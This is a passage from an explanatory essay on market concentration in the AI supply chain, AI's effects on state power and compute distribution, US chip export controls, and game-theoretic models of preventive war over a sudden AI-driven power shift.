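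Since 2023, US authorities have treated a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from 2,500 in their 2010 guidelines. The example exceeds both thresholds. If its two largest companies merged, the index would rise to 5,400. A high score is not illegal in itself, but it makes the authorities more likely to examine a merger closely.

Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for many of the layers that AI depends on. The figures below were the latest available in July 2026, but most describe the market in 2025.

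| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models through OpenRouter | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Software for designing chips | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | about 86% (one company) | about 7,400 or more |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
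| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Accelerators are the chips that do most of the calculations for AI. Packaging joins them to high-bandwidth memory to form a working unit, and lithography machines print the circuits. Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, but one company's 86% share alone contributes 7,396 (86 squared), so the true figure can't be much lower. That company is evidently Nvidia. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. The lower 86% figure may not mean that Nvidia lost market share, because accelerators are a broader category, which can include the chips that Google designs for itself.

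The chips are also made in very few places. Taiwan has 92% of the capacity to manufacture the most advanced logic chips, according to an older estimate that Akimitsu uses. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that a large price increase would hardly matter. If an input accounts for 0.1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only 0.1%. But a manufacturer that can't get gallium or a substitute can't make those chips at all.

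The index for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between many companies' models, so its users are the least likely to stay with one provider. The index also measures use rather than revenue, which gives cheap models more weight. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and warns that it comes from a single platform. A second measure counts how many frontier models each organisation released in 2025 and gives an index of only about 490, but it treats a model with few users the same as one with hundreds of millions, and it doesn't measure revenue either.

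Better sales data exist for cloud computing, which AI developers rent to train and run their models. Customers spent $107 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from $68 billion two years earlier. Over the same period, the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61% to 63%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon had 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Spending reached a record $129 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* put the three companies' combined share at 67% in the second quarter, but this may not be directly comparable with the earlier figures.

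Akimitsu's cloud index of 1,410 matches the sum of the three leaders' squared market shares in the third quarter of 2025. It leaves out all smaller providers, so the true index is somewhat higher, though perhaps still below 1,800.

Market shares also don't show the ties between layers of the AI supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used an AI model to extract deals and other relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in the same company. In February 2026 one news report said Nvidia would probably invest about $20 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive said the larger sum had never been a commitment. When a chip company invests in a customer, some of the money can come back as chip orders, so such a deal is weaker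 evidence of demand than an ordinary sale. Chip purchases alone can also be very large. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could get permission to sell them.

Cen and colleagues also found that relationships in computing hardware were more concentrated than those in models, which is consistent with Akimitsu's ranking. But they count relationships rather than sales, so a small pilot project can count as much as a multibillion-dollar order. Their search started from 36 model developers and used mostly English-language sources. They conclude that concentration is rising, and the share of relationships held by the top 10% of organisations has tended to rise. But the number of equal-sized organisations that would give the same HHI has also tended to rise, which would mean less concentration.

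### Evidence that the lead may not last

The AI market changed so quickly that Korinek and Vipra had to rewrite their paper on it. Their first draft, in September 2023, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a clear technological lead. At the end of that year, 69% of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI and Microsoft for products based on OpenAI's models. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which users compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. Users preferred the top model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time, so the leaders were close substitutes. Google and Anthropic had each held first place at some point during 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three 17 months after it was founded.

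Prices also fell. OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Many observers thought the leading laboratories barely covered their variable costs, which is what economists expect when companies with near-identical products keep undercutting each other. In the example above, this undercutting would push the price towards $1, and no company would recover its $10 billion.

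Low prices are therefore good for customers but poor evidence that many companies will survive. In the 2000s, many digital platforms competed fiercely for years at heavy losses. Most failed or were acquired, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits. Some AI companies have already given up their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller laboratory, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in these deals.

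New companies have also succeeded in the cloud market. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years and became one of the ten largest providers, according to Synergy Research Group. This weakens the large cloud companies' position, but not that of the chip makers who supply them all.

Open-weight models are perhaps the strongest evidence against a lasting oligopoly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the frontier. Companies can adapt them without paying for the original training. This limits what the leading companies can charge, because a customer who wants to summarise documents or answer routine emails has little reason to pay a high price for a model that will have a free equivalent in a few months.

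A four-month lag still matters when being first brings a lasting advantage. A company that signs a ten-year contract with a government keeps the customer even after competitors catch up. An attacker who finds a security flaw can use it before defenders have a tool good enough to find it. The same lag also matters more if progress speeds up. If frontier models improve by one unit a month, a developer four months behind is four units behind, but if AI research assistants raise the pace to five units a month, it is 20 units behind.

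The lag could also grow, because open-weight models depend on companies choosing to release them, and those companies could stop. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and had started too late to compete at the frontier, and its licence still excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Running a free model also takes chips and electricity, so open weights do little to reduce concentration in the layers where it is highest.

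### From market power to political power

Governments buy AI from the same companies as everyone else. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by whether they mostly supply others or mostly buy from them. The chip manufacturer TSMC was at the supplying end, and US federal agencies and the US military were near the buying end. The ranking shows that the agencies are customers, but not whether they could replace their suppliers. A ministry that has built its daily work around one company's model may hesitate to fine that company or let it fail. An agency can still switch if it keeps its systems compatible with several models, but it has much less choice over the chips they run on.

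Large profits also pay for lobbying. The economist Luigi Zingales has argued that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to seek political power, since it has more money to spend and more to lose. Any favourable rules it wins then protect the profits that paid for the lobbying. Akimitsu applies this argument to AI. The argument is plausible, but it concerns large companies in general and doesn't show that AI companies have already obtained particular laws this way. Companies can also lobby for stricter rules. Korinek and Vipra warn that the documentation required by the European Union's AI Act may be hardest on small companies, so a large one could gain from rules that it can easily afford to follow.

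Control over access may be the most direct source of power. OpenAI gave some companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. If a model became essential for science or defence, choosing which countries could use it would be a political decision. Google and Anthropic released their first models later in Europe than elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that strict rules could drive companies away from the EU, which has no laboratory among the leaders they list. The companies may have needed more time to comply with the law. Even so, a regulator who expects voters to complain about missing products has a reason to regulate the companies less strictly.

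In the most extreme case that Korinek and Vipra consider, AI can do any cognitive work that people can, so the market for AI models becomes the entire economy. The companies in control would then have more power than any company has had before. Korinek and Vipra call this scenario speculative but think policymakers should prepare for it.

The usual reply is that companies remain subject to the states that host them. A company can't move a data centre quickly, and it has no police or army. Courts and officials already constrain AI companies. The documents that Cen and colleagues collected include a German court's finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright and xAI's agreement with Mississippi to remove temporary turbines. Nvidia needed permission to sell its advanced chips to ByteDance.

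This reply is convincing for a powerful government that hosts the companies and is willing to confront them. It is much less convincing for a country that hosts no important laboratory, cloud provider or chip factory, because its main bargaining tool is access to its own market, which may be worth little to the company if the market is small. The host government may also side with the company against foreign regulators, in which case the company's power adds to the host state's.

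### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities acted earlier on generative AI than they had on social media and search. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised concerns about generative AI in June 2023, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for the market that September. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, and it published a study of such partnerships in 2025. The US Department of Justice investigated Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use chips more efficiently. In July 2024 the American, British and EU authorities issued a rare joint statement warning that partnerships and control over inputs could reduce competition.

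Most of these steps gathered information or announced principles. The British authority went further in October 2025, when it gave Google "strategic market status" in search. The authority can now consider stricter rules for Google, including for AI-generated search results. However, it based the decision on Google's long-standing dominance in search, not on its share of the AI model market.

Korinek and Vipra feared early on that Microsoft could use its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider to cripple the company. That worry has become less serious. By April 2026 the partnership was no longer exclusive, according to a report that Cen and colleagues collected, and OpenAI also offered its models through Google's cloud.

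The available remedies have drawbacks. Forcing companies to share data could help newcomers but conflict with privacy law. Forcing them to publish their research, or encouraging open-weight releases, would spread the technology but could also help people misuse it. More competition may lead developers to spend less time on safety. The remedies may also come too late. Korinek and Vipra write that a company must meet the EU Digital Markets Act's criteria for a "gatekeeper" for three years before the special obligations apply, and they doubt that this is fast enough for AI.

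Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are in foreign or state hands. This is slightly overstated, since EU competition law applies to ASML, a Dutch company. But no authority can create a second maker of ASML's machines by breaking up the company, and American regulators can't order China to open its gallium industry. Governments have turned to export controls and subsidies instead. The United States has set aside more than $50 billion for domestic chip research and manufacturing, the EU €43 billion for its own chip strategy, and China $47.5 billion in its latest state-backed fund.

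## How advanced AI could shift power between states

Governments are paying for chip factories partly because they expect AI to make their countries more powerful. AI could do this by making a country richer, speeding up its military research, or giving it control over something other countries need. A country can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

### Three routes from AI to national power

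To grow richer through AI, a country needs computing power, electricity, skilled workers, and firms willing to reorganise around the technology. If workers then produce more, tax revenue rises, and the government can pay for more ships, research and foreign aid without raising tax rates. A bigger market also gives the country more to offer or withhold in negotiations. Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, expects AI's economic effects to help define the global balance of power, though she thinks nobody can say with much confidence which countries will gain most.

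Reorganising around a new technology is often the slow step in gaining from it, as it was with electricity. Early electrified factories gained little until their owners replaced one large motor with many small ones. Forecasts of the eventual gain from AI depend heavily on assumptions. In one of Epoch AI's economic models, AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, but only if human-level AI needs no more than about 2,500 times the compute of the largest training run so far. An OpenAI team writing on international security cites this model and warns that a country could invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and fall behind rivals that had invested more wisely, perhaps in a different technology.

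AI could shift military power by speeding up research. Models that can help scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results should lead to new sensors, materials or codebreaking methods sooner than rivals planned for. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US Navy's newest missile submarines, which it expects to use for decades, would have to hide from sensors that their designers did not expect.

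That tenfold speed-up is the OpenAI team's illustration, not a forecast, and there is still little evidence on how AI affects science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI could slow science down, because a model that predicts well from a wrong theory gives researchers less reason to replace the theory. AI has shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make magnetic submarine detectors more practical, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even after a breakthrough, engineers would still have to build such a detector, test it at sea and produce it in quantity.

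A country that controls a scarce input can gain power even if its economy doesn't grow, because it can set conditions for buyers or cut them off. This leverage fails when the target finds a substitute, smuggles the goods or retaliates. Before the First World War, makers of explosives relied on natural saltpetre, most of it from Chile. German chemists then learned to make nitrogen compounds from air (the Haber–Bosch process), which made a blockade of saltpetre much less effective.

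### Inventing first or adopting widely

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, computers and AI, can improve work in almost every industry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that such a technology changes the balance of power only after ordinary firms across the economy have adopted it, which takes decades. On this view, the state that gains the most is the one with the most engineers able to adapt the technology to a mine or a factory, even if another state has better scientists. Officials often assume instead that the state that invents a technology first will gain the most, since an early lead in a fast-growing industry brings large profits, skilled workers and a head start on the next invention.

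Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) examines how armed forces adopt innovations. Horowitz asks how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies went further in massing carriers into striking forces. Admirals who had spent their careers on battleships found that change hard to accept.

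For many armed forces, reorganizing to use AI may be harder than paying for it, because AI software is cheap to copy. An army that buys an AI planning system still has to retrain its staff, decide which officers may act on the system's advice, and persuade its branches to share data. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told the OpenAI team that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut, meaning that armed forces cannot benefit from AI they are not organized to use.

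The competition between Germany and the United States before 1914 is a good test of the two theories. German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities led in chemistry. Yet the United States became the leading industrial power, which is hard to explain if a lead in new science-based industries is enough. Ding credits the spread of machine tools through American industry, helped by schools that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.

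The case supports Ding's argument but doesn't prove it, because the United States also had more people, a huge domestic market and abundant raw materials. Inventing first also mattered to Germany in wartime, when the Haber–Bosch process helped keep its munitions factories supplied during the British blockade. A plausible reading is that broad adoption matters more over several decades, while a single breakthrough can matter a great deal in a war that starts soon after it.

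### Who has the compute

Researchers can count chips more easily than they can measure how widely an economy uses AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself) and about 18% everywhere else. The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly estimates, puts it at 60–63% a year for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but they were on average only about half as powerful as those elsewhere.

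An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, puts the United States' share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. It measures the performance of known chip clusters, so the difference between 15% and 10% doesn't show that China lost ground. The Chinese figures are also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's cluster data, warned readers to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

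Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so China would have about 12%, close to the other estimates.

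Customers can rent computing power from abroad, so a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. New American rules, described below, may prevent that.

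The United States is ahead in invention and probably in paid use as well, so these figures can't show which theory is right. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate, but revenue understates the use of cheap or free Chinese models. If Chinese factories, hospitals and local governments adopted slightly weaker models more widely than their American counterparts adopted the best ones, Ding's theory would favour China and the other theory would favour the United States. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to compare productivity in ordinary industries, because test scores for the newest models are weak evidence of adoption.

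### Measuring the compute a state can use

A government in a crisis also needs to be able to use the compute on its territory, and five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The OpenAI team therefore proposes two measures. *National Inference Compute* is the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality, measured, for example, in tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per second. *Compute Mobilization Latency* is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose to when that capacity is available.

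In a hypothetical case, country A has five times as much compute as country B, but most of A's compute belongs to companies that have other customers and lack clearance for secret work.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National Inference Compute (million tokens per second) | 100 | 20 |
| Part the government can take over (million tokens per second) | 50 | 10 |
| Compute Mobilization Latency | 60 days | 5 days |

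For the first 60 days, B's government has some AI capacity for the crisis and A's has none. A then produces five times as much per day as B, but its total output doesn't overtake B's until about day 74, so B is better placed for a short crisis and A for a long war.

Model quality matters as much as the rate of output. If a task needs a better model than any B has, B's useful output for that task is zero, however many tokens its models can produce. Neither measure accounts for Horowitz's problem of adoption, since an army can receive plenty of output and ignore it.

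### Could one state gain a decisive lead?

Some writers expect one state to pull ahead too quickly for rivals to catch up by inventing or adopting new technology. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* explore how a small lead could become decisive. In this argument, a state would use AI to speed up its AI research, turning a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability. The gap would probably be broad, because models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. The state would then use its systems to break into enemy networks, locate enemy forces and design missile defences, gaining a decisive strategic advantage that would force its rivals to accept its terms.

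The argument depends on AI bringing sudden gains, which could happen in planning. A way of moving supplies might look attractive for five steps and turn into a disaster at the sixth. A system that looks only five steps ahead would choose it, but one more step of reliable foresight would avoid the disaster. A modest difference in compute could therefore produce a large difference in results. A rival has time to respond to gradual gains but may not have time to respond to sudden ones, and its leaders may consider attacking first.

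A state's lead in AI may not last, partly because the technology spreads. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so the leader would have little time to turn better software into military superiority.

Spies could shorten the lead further. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it, although running the model still takes chips. Spies in the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union test a nuclear weapon in 1949, four years after the United States. Washington could not use its monopoly during those four years to impose its will on Moscow. A rival may also discover a secret independently. Outside researchers rediscovered and published an encryption method that British intelligence had kept secret for years, and capable AI could make such rediscoveries more common. AI could also help the leading state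 hide its work, because a discovery made inside a small data centre leaves little for foreign intelligence services to see.

A state with an excellent design for a missile interceptor still needs metal, factories, test ranges and trained crews to field it. AI can speed up some of this work, and robots may later do more of it, but in the first months of an AI lead, production would depend on existing industry. A state with weaker models and more factories might field a new weapon sooner.

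Nuclear deterrence is probably the most serious objection. If a rival has 200 warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them, ten remain, enough to destroy several cities. The state leading in AI would need to be nearly certain of destroying or intercepting almost all the warheads, and it could not rehearse the attack. AI could weaken deterrence by making submarines easier to find, but the rival could respond with decoys, mobile launchers and more warheads.

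Together, these objections make it unlikely that a short lead alone would give a state a decisive advantage. They are much weaker if the lead is long and AI also speeds up manufacturing. A nuclear arsenal also does little to protect a country from losing export markets or access to chips.

### How export controls on chips work

The United States already uses control over chips to slow China. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. Because it depends on American technology to make them, US law lets Washington require a licence even for many chips that never enter the United States. An exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse.

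The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has changed course several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into licensing tiers and placed controls on the trained parameters of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. On 19 November 2026 BIS introduced an interim rule on remote access to GPUs and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

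| Export | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China | Barred |
| H200 and similar chips to China | Case-by-case licence, with volume capped at half of US sales, testing in the US and a 25% tariff |
| Chips for data centres anywhere that serve Chinese-owned companies | Licence needed if those companies get more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power |
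| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence needed, with an exception for US-headquartered companies |
| Chips to the United Arab Emirates | Licence needed, with an exception for pre-approved entities |

The limit of 750 chips is low compared with the roughly 10,000 H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained in recent months, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online.

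Export approval also does not guarantee delivery. By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested for Chinese companies, according to congressional figures in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). But Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced it had stopped shipping them, without saying why or for how long.

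### Do the controls slow China or spur it?

The controls seem to limit China's supply of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Tencent's president said the new remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. He has an interest in looser rules, but he would have little reason to complain if Chinese substitutes were good enough.

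There is also evidence that the controls encourage substitutes. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials approved sales of the H200 partly to slow this. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. It also cites a report that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of an advanced type of memory. If CXMT can mass-produce it, Epoch AI's lower forecast for Huawei will probably prove wrong.

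It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Beijing also turned away H200s that Washington had approved, which showed that it would accept a shortage now to secure customers for Chinese chipmakers. The controls can slow China for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Whether that benefits Washington overall depends largely on whether the next few years matter more than the following decade. People who expect a decisive advantage soon will think they do, though anyone who agrees with Ding has more reason to doubt it.

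The controls' effect on Chinese models is less clear than their effect on chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical traces of such chips in published Chinese models. If this is right, the quality of Chinese models is evidence that companies are getting around the controls, rather than that Chinese chips are good enough. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though customs records can also differ for innocent reasons.

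China can retaliate through its own chokepoints. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy comes from China. Overall, though, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

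### Middle powers and the Global South

Most countries have neither a frontier AI laboratory nor control over a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that advanced AI could remove richer countries' demand for the cheap labour that many poorer countries now sell them. Online work such as telemarketing and IT support would probably go first, because companies can bring it home and automate it. If AI also makes robots more capable, factories could move back to richer countries too.

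The countries affected would face worse terms of trade, meaning their exports would buy fewer imports. Suppose a country sells call-centre work at $10 an hour and buys foreign software at $100 a licence. It must sell ten hours of work to buy each licence. If competition from AI cuts the price of that work to $5 an hour, it must sell 20. Richer countries would lose jobs too, but Abungu and colleagues think poorer ones are at greater risk because labour has long been their main advantage in trade.

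This is a prediction, and cheap AI could also help poorer countries. A clinic with no specialist might get useful advice from a model, and a small firm might get software it could never have paid programmers to write. Abungu and colleagues use Myanmar to show how fast such technology can spread. Internet access there rose from less than 1% of people in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. The internet gave people information and new ways to earn money, but it also helped spread hate speech against minorities. Wide adoption of AI may raise incomes, as Ding's theory suggests, while leaving a country dependent on foreign companies. Abungu and colleagues fear that a weaker economy would deepen this dependence, because a poorer country has less to bargain with.

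Pooling compute is one response. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's compute, Europe about 5%, and all other countries except the United States about 11%. If Europe and those other countries pooled their compute, they would have slightly more than China, but dozens of governments would have to agree on who gets to use it and who pays.

A smaller country can also join a bloc led by a large one. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Membership could bring chips and investment, but the leading state can change the terms. The November rule affected some of Washington's partners as well as its rivals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the two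 categories that avoid a new licence requirement. Those that BIS had not already approved under the other category faced immediate disruption.

Smaller models offer governments more independence at a lower price. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers chose and cleaned the training data carefully. A government could run a model of that size on its own machines to translate documents or answer questions about benefits, and no foreign company could switch it off. The government would still need imported chips, and matching Grok 4 on several tests doesn't make a small model equal to the best ones at difficult research.

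## How a coming shift in power can lead to war

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might start a war, even if no state ever gains one. A state that expects to be much weaker in five years has a reason to fight while its chances are still good. But the rising state wants to avoid a war, especially before it has grown strong, so it has good reason to offer its rival enough to keep the peace. Explaining preventive war therefore also requires answering the harder question of why such an offer might fail.

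### Why war needs explaining

The political scientist James Fearon illustrated the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two players who must divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

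The same reasoning applies to unequal opponents. Suppose that state A wins a war with probability *p*, that the prize is worth 1, and that fighting loses A *a* and B *b*, whoever wins. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Both states therefore prefer any deal between these limits to war, and the range of such deals widens as the losses from war grow. This holds if the states can divide the prize finely and their leaders don't enjoy gambling with it.

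Fearon asked why even careful leaders who weigh the losses from war sometimes fail to reach a deal. He did not deny that leaders can be irrational, or that some profit from wars in which other people die. Greed and the lack of a world government to prevent war are not enough to explain the failure, because even greedy states save money by settling.

One of his answers is that rivals keep military secrets. If each player in the $100 example is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split satisfies both. Talking doesn't correct the mistake, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and so neither believes the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians underrated Japan's army. Japan could not convince them by simply announcing how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely. Advanced AI could create similar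 problems. A state could prove it can break into a rival's network by revealing the flaw it would use, but the rival would then fix the flaw.

Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal exists but one side can't be trusted to keep it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that this explains some wars better than secrecy does. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, and many civil wars continue for years after both sides know each other's strength well. Powell traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

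### A model of preventive war

A two-period model with invented numbers shows how this works. A declining state has a 50% chance of beating its rival in a war today, but will have only a 20% chance after the rival makes a breakthrough in AI. The disputed prize is worth 1 today and 4 in the future. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect half of 5, minus 0.1, which is 2.4. If it waits, the rival can give it at most today's entire prize, worth 1. After the breakthrough, the rival has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 20% of 4, minus 0.1, or 0.7. Waiting is worth at most 1.7 in total, so the declining state attacks.

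Both sides would have preferred a deal. An equal split of the total would give each 2.5 instead of 2.4. To get its 2.5, the declining state would need 1.5 of the future prize on top of today's 1, but its rival will by then be strong enough to make it accept 0.7. The rival may sincerely promise 1.5 today, but no court will enforce that promise later.

The table compares this case with two others.

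| Case | Later chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting if the rival gives up today's prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain | 20% | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Gradual gain | 45% | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear deterrence | 20% | 3 | −0.5 | at least 1 |

If the rival gains power gradually, the declining state can still expect to get 1.7 of the future prize (45% of 4, minus 0.1). Waiting can then be better for it than fighting now, so the rival can prevent war by offering what it has today. The declining state is indifferent between fighting now and waiting if its chance of winning later is 37.5%. Below that, nothing the rival can give up today is enough to prevent war.

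Speed matters more than the final size of the shift. Suppose the same total prize arrives in five instalments of 1, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% in four equal steps. Its chance in the next period is 42.5%, and fighting then would be worth 1.6. Waiting is therefore worth up to 2.6 (this period's instalment of 1 plus 1.6), compared with 2.4 for fighting now. Waiting is also the better choice at every later step, even though the state ends up as weak as it would after a sudden shift.

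Powell's general condition is that war follows if the rising state's power, meaning what it could secure by fighting, grows by more than the two sides save by keeping the peace. In the case of a sudden gain, the rival could secure 2.4 by fighting today and 3.1 after its breakthrough, and this gain of 0.7 is larger than the 0.2 that peace saves. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and so keeps the savings from peace. Waiting would then be worth up to 1.9 to that state instead of 1.7, which is still less than the 2.4 it could secure by fighting today.

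If both sides have nuclear weapons, war might reduce each side's payoff by 3. Fighting today is then worth −0.5 to the declining state, so it would do better by keeping the peace even if it got nothing in either period. The rival's breakthrough is as sudden as before, but the declining state accepts it because war is now too destructive.

This result assumes that the worst a dominant rival can do is take the whole future prize. If leaders expect the rival to overthrow or kill them, they might value the future at −2, so that waiting is worth −1 and attacking looks less bad. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that governments in a winner-takes-all race would see the loss of sovereignty as worse than nuclear war. How many governments would choose war depends on what they expect a dominant rival to do. The rival could promise restraint, but that promise has the same commitment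 problem.

The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds, that each acts as a single decision-maker, and that a war today permanently settles the dispute. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, because bombing a data centre doesn't erase what the researchers know, and a rich country can rebuild. An attack that only delays the breakthrough by two years is worth much less than one that prevents it.

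### Preventive motives in past wars

In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it is certain that its rival will never attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had controlled much of the Gulf's oil, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used the oil to gain a great deal of bargaining power. A state that fell behind in AI could similarly go to war over the trade terms or territorial concessions it expected its rival to demand.

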